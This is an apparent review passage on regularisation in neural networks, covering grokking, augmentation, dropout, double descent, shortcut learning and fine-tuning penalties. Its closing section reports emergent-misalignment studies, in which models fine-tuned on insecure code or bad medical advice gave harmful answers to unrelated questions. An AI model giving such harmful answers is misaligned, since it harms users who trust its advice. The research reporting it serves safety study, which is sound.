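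How much a high weight norm delays generalisation depends on whether the weights set the scale of the network's output. In a small attention model without normalisation, holding the norm at 1.15 times its normal value instead of 0.85 times increased the median delay from 718 steps to 73,966. With layer normalisation, holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed generalisation by a factor of two at most. Networks also grokked at a norm set by the weight decay on a different task, finding which few bits in a string determine the label. There, holding the norm high had no more effect than weaker decay would have had.

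### How much decay works

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied weight decay on addition modulo 97 with 20% of the table for training. They ran each setting three times for up to 400,000 steps:

| Network and optimiser | Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD | 0.00001 | 0 | – |
| Fully connected, SGD | 0.0001 | 3 | 220,000 |
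| Fully connected, SGD | 0.0005 | 3 | 45,333 |
| Fully connected, SGD | 0.001 | 3 | 25,333 |
| Fully connected, SGD | 0.002 | 0 | – |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | 0 | – |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.1 | 3 | 202,667 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.5 | 3 | 35,333 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 1 | 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 2 | 3 | 65,333 |
| Transformer, AdamW | 5 | 3 | 24,000 |

The useful range of weight decay is narrow for the fully connected network, which cannot fit its training data at twice the best setting. Manir and Rupa describe grokking as confined to a narrow range, but their transformer worked at every setting from 0.1 to 5. The transformer's best value is also uncertain, since five runs at a decay of 5 gave a mean delay of 50,800 steps instead of 24,000.

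Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained fully connected networks with AdamW in 384 settings and found a lower limit on the weight decay that led to generalisation, but no upper limit. Nearly all runs generalised with a decay of 1 or 3, but fewer than 60% did with 0.1. In the fitted formula, doubling the training data cut the time to generalise by a factor of four, doubling the decay cut it by a factor of about 1.6, and doubling the network's width cut it by a factor of only 1.2. The theorem of Notsawo and colleagues would predict a factor of two for the decay, but it covers plain gradient descent, not AdamW.

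### From arithmetic tables to natural data

On modular addition, the amount of data largely determines which hypothesis has the lower norm, and the penalty mostly determines how soon the network switches to it. The penalty also has to suit the task. Weight decay works on modular addition because the Fourier rule has a low norm. On the sparse problem of Notsawo and colleagues, an L2 penalty moves the network from one wrong solution to another.

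Delayed generalisation also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, text and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. To get it on natural data, however, they had to start from unusually large weights. A network with such weights memorises quickly, and weight decay then has to reduce the norm a long way. The sharp delay therefore comes partly from the training set-up.

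Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother learning on realistic tasks. Modular addition has one general rule that needs small weights, one lookup table that needs large weights, and nothing in between. Language needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on. These probably differ widely in how large their weights must be and how quickly they are learned, so a network could improve a little at a time.

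The delay also requires the network to see the same examples repeatedly. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition with new random sums at every step, training and test loss fell together. The delay returned when they trained it on only 700 sums. A language model that reads most of its text once is closer to the first case, although it may still memorise passages that occur many times.

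## When does explicit regularisation improve test performance?

In modular addition, researchers know the correct rule and can check whether a network trained with a penalty learns it. Nobody can write down the rule for tasks involving photographs, tables or text, so researchers train the same network with and without a regulariser and compare the test results.

### Switching the regularisers off

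Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on the networks from their random-label experiment, this time with the true labels. On CIFAR-10 the augmentation was random cropping, and on ImageNet it also changed brightness and colour. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column adds dropout for ImageNet, the only case that used it:

| Network and dataset | No regulariser | Weight decay only | Augmentation only | All |
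|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75 | 86.03 | 89.31 | 89.05 |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07 | 77.36 | 79.66 | 81.22 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39 | 53.35 | – | – |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 59.80 | 67.18 | 72.95 | 77.84 |

Augmentation raised test accuracy by about 3.6 points for both convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and by 13 points on ImageNet. Weight decay raised it by 0.3 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7 on ImageNet. With augmentation on, weight decay lowered the small Inception's accuracy by about a quarter of a point, which may be noise, since the paper reports no spread between runs.

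Architecture mattered more than the regularisers on CIFAR-10, where the small Inception with no regulariser beat the fully regularised AlexNet. The regularisers also did not prevent memorisation. With both weight decay and dropout, Inception v3 still fitted 91% of ImageNet's labels after the researchers had randomised them.

Early stopping could have raised accuracy on ImageNet from 59.80% to 63.16% without regularisers, and from 67.18% to 72.57% with weight decay. These are upper limits, because the researchers chose the stopping point using the test set. On CIFAR-10, they saw no gain from early stopping.

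Augmentation was the most useful regulariser in every row that included it, and two later papers argue that it can replace the others. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, found that weight decay and dropout adapt badly when the architecture or the amount of training data changes, while augmentation keeps working. They left every other setting at values the original designers had chosen for networks with weight decay and dropout, which put networks without either at a disadvantage. A follow-up, *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019), reports that networks trained with augmentation alone beat those trained with all three.

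A result on ImageNet seems to contradict this, since adding weight decay and dropout to augmentation raised accuracy by almost five percentage points. Both results can hold if weight decay and dropout have to be tuned for each network and dataset, as they had been for Inception v3 on ImageNet. Augmentation needs less adjustment because a cropped photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, whichever network is trained on it.

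### Tables of numbers

Convolution and cropping don't help with tabular data, on which ordinary fully connected networks have long performed worse than ensembles of decision trees. In *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021) tested how far regularisation alone could close the gap. They used the same network throughout, with nine layers of 512 units, and chose its learning rate and other settings to suit training without regularisation. For each of 40 datasets, they then searched for the best combination of 13 techniques, including weight decay, dropout, several kinds of augmentation and averaging weights over training. The search covered 19 settings and was limited to 760 configurations or four days per dataset.

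In a 2021 comparison, the tuned networks significantly outperformed neural architectures designed for tables, and also XGBoost, a standard tree method. The datasets had between 452 and 416,188 rows, so the result is not confined to tiny samples. It does depend on searching for a good combination of regularisers for each dataset, because the best combination varies. Kadra and colleagues also used only one split of each dataset into training, validation and test rows. Their regularisers include batch normalisation and skip connections, architectural changes that make training easier, so some of the gain may come from better optimisation.

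### How much data a regulariser replaces

Accuracy points are hard to compare across datasets. A more useful unit is the amount of extra data that would give the same improvement.

In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) compared regularisation with extra data for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and have much less knowledge of images built in than convolutional networks. Models of various sizes trained on the public dataset ImageNet-21k with more augmentation, regularisation and computing power matched or beat counterparts trained on Google's private JFT-300M, which is more than ten times larger. The combination gave about the same benefit as a tenfold increase in data, but because it included extra computing power, the gain cannot be attributed to regularisation alone.

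*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) calculates an exchange rate between single augmentations and real images. The researchers trained networks with an augmentation on 48,000 images from CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and without it on up to 192,000. They fitted a power law to the accuracies and used it to estimate how many real images would match the augmented result. On test images corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage, some augmentations had no exchange rate because the fitted curve never reached their accuracy. A network learns little about blurred images from thousands more clean ones, so an augmentation can supply information that more data of the same kind would not.

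### The double descent peak

In many experiments, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. Researchers call this double descent. Classical statistics predicts the first fall and the rise, but not the second fall. The same peak can appear as the amount of training data grows, so adding data can make predictions worse.

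Linear regression is enough to produce it. Suppose there are 100 independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1, the true weights have a squared norm of 1, and the labels contain noise of variance 0.25. The table shows the average excess error, which is the squared error on new examples beyond the noise that no model can predict. The middle column is for the smallest-norm solution that gradient descent reaches from zero. The last column adds λ‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors, with λ = 25:

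| Training examples | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 1, so with 90 or 110 examples, the fit without a penalty is worse than ignoring the inputs. It is also worse than the same method with 25 examples.

The cause is noise in directions that the data barely cover, as in the early-stopping example. With about as many examples as inputs, the squared inputs along some directions sum to a tiny number c. At c = 0.01 the fitted weight has a variance of 0.25/0.01, or 25, while the whole true weight vector has a squared norm of 1. With far fewer examples than inputs, many solutions fit, and the smallest-norm one avoids such extreme weights. With far more examples, c is large in every direction. The penalty multiplies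 each fitted weight by c/(c + λ), which is 0.0004 for the direction with c = 0.01 and close to 1 for directions that the data cover well.

The value λ = 25 comes from the formula dσ²/‖w*‖², where d is the number of inputs, σ² is the variance of the label noise and w* is the vector of true weights. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that for certain linear models with inputs like these, the best L2 penalty makes test error fall steadily as either the data or the model grows. They did not prove this for neural networks, but in their experiments a tuned penalty reduced the peak. Double descent thus arises in under-regularised models near the point where they can just fit the data, and an untuned penalty may leave much of it in place.

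### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The result for the best penalty assumes that all input features have the same variance. Real inputs often have a few high-variance features and many low-variance ones, and the low-variance features can act as a penalty even when no explicit penalty is added.

An earlier example had one strong input, always 1 or −1, and 10,000 weak ones. Suppose the weak inputs are 0.1 or −0.1, the target is the strong input plus noise of variance 0.25, and we fit 100 examples exactly with the smallest-norm weights. The squares of the weak inputs sum to 100 for each example, which acts like an L2 penalty of 100 on the strong input. Its weight is then about 100/(100 + 100), half its true value. By the formula dσ²/‖w*‖², the ideal penalty for one input is 0.25, so the model is heavily over-regularised even without an explicit penalty. Any positive λ makes this worse.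 Setting λ = −50, which rewards large weights, raises the weight to about two thirds and roughly halves the excess error. A λ much further below zero would make the fit unstable.

*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the general rule that, for this kind of model, the best added penalty is the ideal penalty minus the amount the weak inputs already supply. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) derives negative optimal penalties for a broader family of linear problems, and shows cases in which a zero or negative penalty helps a two-layer neural network. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) credits Dmitry Kobak and colleagues with observing a negative optimal penalty on real data in 2020.

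Zhang and colleagues had found the milder version, in which the best penalty is about zero. They fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on a very large set of fixed features, and reached a test error of 1.2%. Adding a penalty did not improve it. But on CIFAR-10, with features from a random convolutional network, an L2 penalty lowered the error from 17% to 15%.

### Text that a model sees once

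Early transformers inherited dropout from image networks, and BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a rate of 0.1. Recent open language models such as LLaMA don't report using it. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether omitting dropout makes sense by training models with and without it. They trained BERT on ten billion tokens, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights on a large text collection.

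The models trained without dropout had lower loss on held-out text, judged grammar better, and answered questions better after fine-tuning. They were only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A dropout rate of 0.15 hurt less than 0.3. Using dropout only for the first 35% of training, as other researchers had recommended, also gave worse models than using none. Since a single pass over the training data leaves little overfitting to prevent, dropout mainly slows learning. Liu and colleagues kept dropout on during fine-tuning, where the model sees the same examples two or three times.

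Dropout can still be worth using in a single pass if it saves computation. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, studied layer dropout, which randomly skips whole transformer layers, so the skipped layers need no computation. Before they tuned where and when to skip, a rate of 0.1 raised validation loss by 3.2% for a model with 271 million weights and by 2.8% for one with 503 million. Their tuned schedule skips later layers more often and reduces skipping as training goes on. Over more than 2,400 runs, with models of up to 8.2 billion weights, it reached similar or lower loss with up to 25% less training computation. The trained models could also run with layers skipped when in use, which made them up to 1.5 times as fast. These efficiency gains don't show that dropout led the models to a better rule.

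### Text that a model sees many times

Whether a regulariser can help with repeated text depends on how much harm the repetition does. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this with one fixed training recipe by comparing each run on repeated text with one-pass runs on fresh text. A model with 59 million weights that trained four times on a billion tokens did as well as if it had seen about 3.4 billion fresh tokens once, so each of the three billion repeated tokens was worth about 0.81 of a fresh one. For a model with a billion weights, the value was 0.59.

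In their main set of runs, a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of fresh text. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model saw up to 20 tokens per weight in total, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per weight. The loss above that of a run on the same number of fresh tokens followed

0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte, with z = (R − 1)N/U,

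where R is the number of passes, N the number of weights and U the number of different tokens. For 300 million weights and a billion tokens, this gives 0.018 after four passes and 0.10 after sixteen. With a billion different tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to 4 for one with 2 billion. A regulariser therefore has little to repair in the first few passes, and more to repair in large models on small collections of text.

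Whether dropout helps can depend on how much the training data repeats. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the total number of training tokens fixed and repeated the same text between 1 and 1,024 times. A high dropout rate made models worse when there was little repetition, but greatly reduced the damage from heavy repetition.

They also compared ordinary transformers with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. On fresh text, a mixture-of-experts model had an average validation loss of 4.46, against 4.81 for an ordinary model that used the same number of weights per token. When the text was repeated 32 times, the mixture-of-experts model did worse, with a loss of 6.32 against 5.48. It had about three times as many weights in total to memorise with. Strong dropout restored its lead even at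 64 repetitions, although no regulariser matched training on fresh text. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, had also found that a suitable dropout rate did not make up for the lack of fresh text when they repeated 134 million tokens 256 times.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* gives the size of the gain from dropout at 120 passes over three billion tokens, with a model of 0.6 billion weights. The scores are average accuracies in per cent on six benchmarks:

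| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.1 | 46.83 |
| Diffusion language model | 48.08 |
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.5 | 49.95 |
| Ordinary, dropout of 0.1 in the fully connected layers | 51.30 |

Where the dropout goes matters too. The same rate in the attention layers kept validation loss from rising but hardly improved the benchmark scores.

Jha and colleagues found no clear effect of weight decay between 0.05 and 0.4, which seems to conflict with the table and with other studies of repeated text, where strong decay helped. The length of the runs may explain the difference. Jha and colleagues trained their smallest models for about 4,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0004, so even a decay of 0.4 would shrink an existing weight by less than half over the whole run. In the 120-pass experiment, a decay of 0.5 acted over about 43,000 steps, enough to shrink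 an existing weight to under 1% of its original size.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that adding noise to the inputs or weights of ordinary models helps when they are trained on repeated text, but not enough to match diffusion models. In the table above, however, ordinary models with a little dropout outperformed diffusion models, which agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that the ordinary models in such comparisons were under-regularised.

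### Altered copies of text

Cropping has no obvious counterpart for text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tried several substitutes on a model with 150 million weights and only 75 million tokens. They corrupted some input tokens, reversed half of the passages, or asked for a token further ahead than the next one. Each method has a best moment, after which the model overfits:

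| Augmentation | Lowest validation loss | Passes at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, usually one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, all equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| Random 15% and one to five ahead, usually one | 3.995 | 44 |
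| Random 5%, reversal, and one to five ahead, usually one | 3.805 | 68 |

The useful augmentations stay close to the test task of predicting the next token from correct text. Randomly replacing tokens and predicting further ahead each help a lot alone, but they interfere with each other because a distant token is hard to predict from corrupted text. They did work together at a replacement rate of 5%.

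The best combination lowered the loss by 0.21, but the baseline model's weight decay was only 0.033. Xu and colleagues added their masked-input loss on top of strong weight decay, which reduced the loss by only 0.006 for a model with 72 million weights and by the 0.03 mentioned earlier for the largest models. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much distinct text. They also report that accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%. This is weak evidence of better understanding, because guessing gives 50%.

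When regularisers fix the same problem, their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains, so an effect size means little without the strength of the baseline. A good combination can still improve performance a great deal. *Pre-training under infinite compute* combined strong weight decay with more passes over the data, larger models and averaging the predictions of several models. Extrapolated to unlimited size, this recipe was 5.17 times as data-efficient as the baseline at 200 million tokens.

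### Built-in symmetry at scale

A network can learn a symmetry from augmented data, or the symmetry can be built in by using an equivariant architecture. Many engineers expect building it in to matter less as data and computing power grow, because a flexible network can learn the symmetry.

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared equivariant and ordinary transformers at predicting how rigid bodies interact. The equivariant transformers needed less data, though data augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary transformers trained for enough passes. The equivariant transformers still did better at every amount of computation tested. Error fell as a power of the computation C, roughly a·C⁻ᵇ. A model with a lower a and the same b needs a constant fraction less computation to reach the same error at any scale, while a higher b makes the advantage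 grow with scale.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that building symmetry into networks that predict the forces on atoms gives an advantage that grows with scale. It also lists successful models without built-in symmetry, including models for protein folding, for predicting the shapes of molecules and other models of atomic forces. Equivariant layers, which build in symmetry, often use complicated operations that are slow to compute, and this can cancel part of their advantage.

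In both studies the symmetry is exact, because the laws of motion do not change when the whole system rotates. Symmetries in photographs are only approximate, and the vision transformers of Steiner and colleagues did well on them with little built-in structure. The evidence supports building in a symmetry, even at large scale, when it is exact and takes little compute. For an approximate symmetry, the soft constraints of Finzi and colleagues are safer.

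### Effects by condition

| Condition | Method | Measured effect | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional networks | Augmentation | +3.6 points (Zhang and colleagues) | A crop keeps its label |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional networks | Weight decay | −0.3 to +1.6 points (Zhang and colleagues) | The architecture already supplies most of the preference |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | Augmentation, weight decay and dropout | +18 points (Zhang and colleagues) | The bare network overfits badly |
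| Tables with 452 to 416,188 rows | Tuned mix of 13 techniques | Beat XGBoost (Kadra and colleagues) | A fully connected network has no built-in preference that suits tables |
| Vision transformers | Augmentation, regularisation and more computation | Worth about ten times the data (Steiner and colleagues) | Makes up for weak built-in knowledge of images |
| About as many examples as inputs, all inputs alike | Tuned L2 penalty | Removes the peak in test error (Nakkiran and colleagues) | Shrinks weights that fit mostly noise |
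| A few strong inputs and many weak ones | Zero or negative L2 penalty | Can beat every positive penalty | The weak inputs already act as a penalty |
| Text seen once | Dropout | Worse on every measure (Liu and colleagues) | Little overfitting to prevent |
| Text seen once | Tuned layer dropout | Similar loss with up to 25% less computation (Elhoushi and colleagues) | Skipped layers cost nothing |
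| Text seen 120 times | Dropout of 0.1 | Benchmark average from 46.8% to 51.3% | Memorising becomes harder |
| Text seen many times, weak weight decay | Altered copies of the text | Loss lower by 0.21 (Chen and colleagues) | The model rarely sees the same passage twice |
| Text seen many times, strong weight decay | Loss on masked inputs | Loss lower by 0.006 to 0.03 (Xu and colleagues) | Weight decay has already removed most of the overfitting |
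| Physical systems with an exact symmetry | Equivariant architecture | Better at every computing budget tested (Brehmer and colleagues) | No computation goes into learning the symmetry |

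## What happens when the preferred rule is the wrong one?

Most of the gains in the last section were measured on test data drawn from the same source as the training data. Two rules that agree on data from that source get the same test score, so a regulariser can raise the score while the network learns a rule that fails on other data.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. In its smallest example, a fully connected network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy drops to chance when position no longer predicts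 shape.

At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Weight sharing would have kept a convolutional network from using the position, but not from counting white pixels.

The same problem occurs in larger cases. Networks that recognise cows on grass can fail to recognise them on a beach. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays did badly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate. More data of the same kind does not remove these shortcuts, since most of the new cow photos would also show grass.

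More data can help if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which the preferred rule minimises the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the rule. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits and is right on 95% of examples, while the true rule takes 5,000 bits and is always right. Recording the shortcut's exceptions takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter total description after about 17,000 examples. If the shortcut is never wrong in training, its total description stays shorter however much data is added. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks moved between features in the order this account predicts. The same account implies that extra data can also hurt, because with enough examples a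 complex but unreliable cue can shorten the total description.

### Ignoring a second good feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to test whether a network with two reliable features uses both. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify well using that feature alone.

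For their image dataset, Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. The photograph alone was enough for 95.4% accuracy. After training, they shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the test images, so that the shuffled half no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs barely changed their accuracy or confidence. This held for four standard convolutional architectures.

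In an artificial dataset, a simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, while each of several complex features predicted it correctly every time. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% test accuracy, but networks trained with it relied on it alone and reached about 95%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. In other experiments, the preference also persisted with L2 penalties, dropout, adversarial training (training on inputs altered to make the network misclassify them) and averaging several networks.

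A classifier that used all the features would have a wider margin, but the margin theorems do not guarantee that a non-linear network will find the widest margin, so the result does not contradict them. Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a stylised version of their data, learns to rely on the simple feature.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial data, where features are easy to define. Real features differ less sharply, and the optimiser also matters, as the experiments with SGD, Adam and Muon showed.

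### The smallest group

When a model relies on a shortcut that usually works, its errors are concentrated in the few examples where the shortcut fails, and average accuracy hides these errors. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and spurious feature and reported the lowest. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on a land background. In CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour, 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

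Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method called group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ the maximum over groups g of L_g(θ).

These are test accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
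| Waterbirds, strong L2 | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

With standard settings, both methods fit nearly every training image, so every group's loss is close to zero and the two objectives hardly differ. Group DRO still helped on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA.

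The strong L2 penalty was 10,000 times the usual value for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. It stopped the networks from fitting every image, so they had to get some wrong. Under ordinary training these were the rarest ones, because misclassifying all 56 waterbirds on land lowers training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Group DRO prevents this by minimising the loss on the worst-performing group. The penalty therefore lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 39 points under ordinary training and raised it by 8 under group DRO.

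Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know the spurious feature in advance. The kind of regularisation that helps also varies with the model. A stronger L2 penalty did not help a language model on MultiNLI, but early stopping with group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

Later papers disagree about how much regularisation matters here. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) concludes that strong regularisation is unnecessary. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but it became the best after the researchers retrained the last layer on balanced groups. In this case, weight decay seems to have affected how the last layer used the features more than which features the network learned. By contrast, *STaR-DRO* (2026)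 reports that raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered validation loss in all nine groups for a language model trained with a method that gives hard groups more weight.

### Classes that augmentation harms

Data augmentation gave the largest gains in the comparisons on photographs, but those gains were also averages. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different strengths of random cropping and averaged the results for each strength over 20 networks. The strongest cropping could keep as little as 8% of a picture. Average accuracy rose with stronger cropping, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on the class "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

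The researchers attribute the harm to crops that may keep the label for one class but destroy it for another, as turning a 6 upside down does. But weight decay and dropout, which use no knowledge of images, also helped some classes and hurt others. The effects of cropping also carried over to a new task. When the researchers froze the network and trained a linear classifier on it for iNaturalist, a collection of 10,000 species, cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%.

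Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) that much of the reported harm comes from ImageNet's labels, because many of its pictures fit several classes but carry only one label. On the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, accuracy fell by about 5 points with the original labels but by only 1 point when any plausible label counted as correct. Under this scoring, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping.

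The paper traces the remaining harm to confusion between classes. A tight crop of a car may show little but a wheel, so the network learns to answer "car" for pictures of wheels. The remedy is to crop cars less, whereas earlier attempts changed the augmentation of the class that suffered, here wheels. Adjusting augmentation in this way raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%.

### Staying close to a pretrained network

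In fine-tuning, the network starts with useful weights, θ₀. An ordinary L2 penalty pulls them towards zero and so away from what the network already knows. Engineers can instead penalise the distance from θ₀. The simplest version, L2-SP, adds

λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on the old weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, multiplies each squared change by an importance Fⱼ, the average squared gradient of the old task's log-likelihood with respect to that weight. Weights that mattered for the old task then move least.

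Another option is to penalise changes in the outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a probability distribution p lies from a distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ).

The penalty is zero only when the old and new models give identical probabilities. If the old model gave one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, changing these to 80% and 20% gives a penalty of 0.04, and changing them to an even split gives a penalty of 0.51. The penalty does not depend on which weights produced the change.

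Suppose the two-weight model has old weights (3, 0), and fine-tuning uses the single example (1, 2) with target 5. A very weak penalty of each kind leads to a different perfect fit:

| Penalty | Weights | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| L2-SP | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, first weight ten times as important | (3.05, 0.98) | 3.05 |
| KL, measured at the input (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 3 |

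Only the KL penalty exactly preserves the old prediction of 3 at (1, 0), and it does so only because someone chose to measure the change at that input.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) imposes a hard constraint by freezing each weight matrix and training only an added low-rank matrix, written as a product of two thin ones. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an update of rank 32 has 64,000 adjustable weights instead of a million. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites earlier findings that low-rank updates usually teach a new skill less well than full fine-tuning but preserve more of the old skills.

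### Narrow lessons, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions in about 20% of cases, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, studied emergent misalignment as a choice between hypotheses. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. Two rules fit these examples: "give bad medical advice" and "give bad answers". The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones, so it had learned something close to the broader rule.

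Making the model learn the narrow rule was difficult. When the researchers mixed in good advice from other fields, the model became broadly misaligned even if only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With one bad example for every twelve good ones, the broad misalignment disappeared, but the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The researchers succeeded with a KL penalty that kept the model's outputs close to the original model's on matching questions from other fields. With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, the model sometimes seemed to have learned the narrow rule, but broad misalignment appeared when they scaled up the learned update.

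They then compared the two solutions in three kinds of update: a single vector added to one layer's activations, a rank-1 LoRA update, and a rank-32 LoRA update.

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each update to a range of norms and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and reached it at a smaller norm.
- **Robustness.** They replaced each update x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At every noise level the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
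- **Reversion.** They started from the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned.

The efficiency measure resembles the one used to explain grokking in modular addition, except that the efficient rule was correct there and is unintended here.

The loss comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because, as one reader replied, the narrow model was trained with an extra penalty, so its higher loss on the medical data is expected. The reversion test largely answers this objection, because training without the penalty moved the model away from the narrow solution.

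Another reply is that the general rule may fit better because it doesn't depend on recognising medical questions. A model following the narrow rule has to classify each question as medical or not, and it will sometimes be unsure. Giving the training answer a probability of 95% produces a cross-entropy loss of 0.05, but giving it 1% produces a loss of 4.6, so a few medical questions misclassified as non-medical can raise the average loss substantially. The general rule avoids these errors, and a purely medical training set never penalises it for misbehaving elsewhere. This is still a hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why pretrained models associate bad medical advice with other kinds of harm, which Turner and colleagues regard as the larger question.

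### How general is the general solution?

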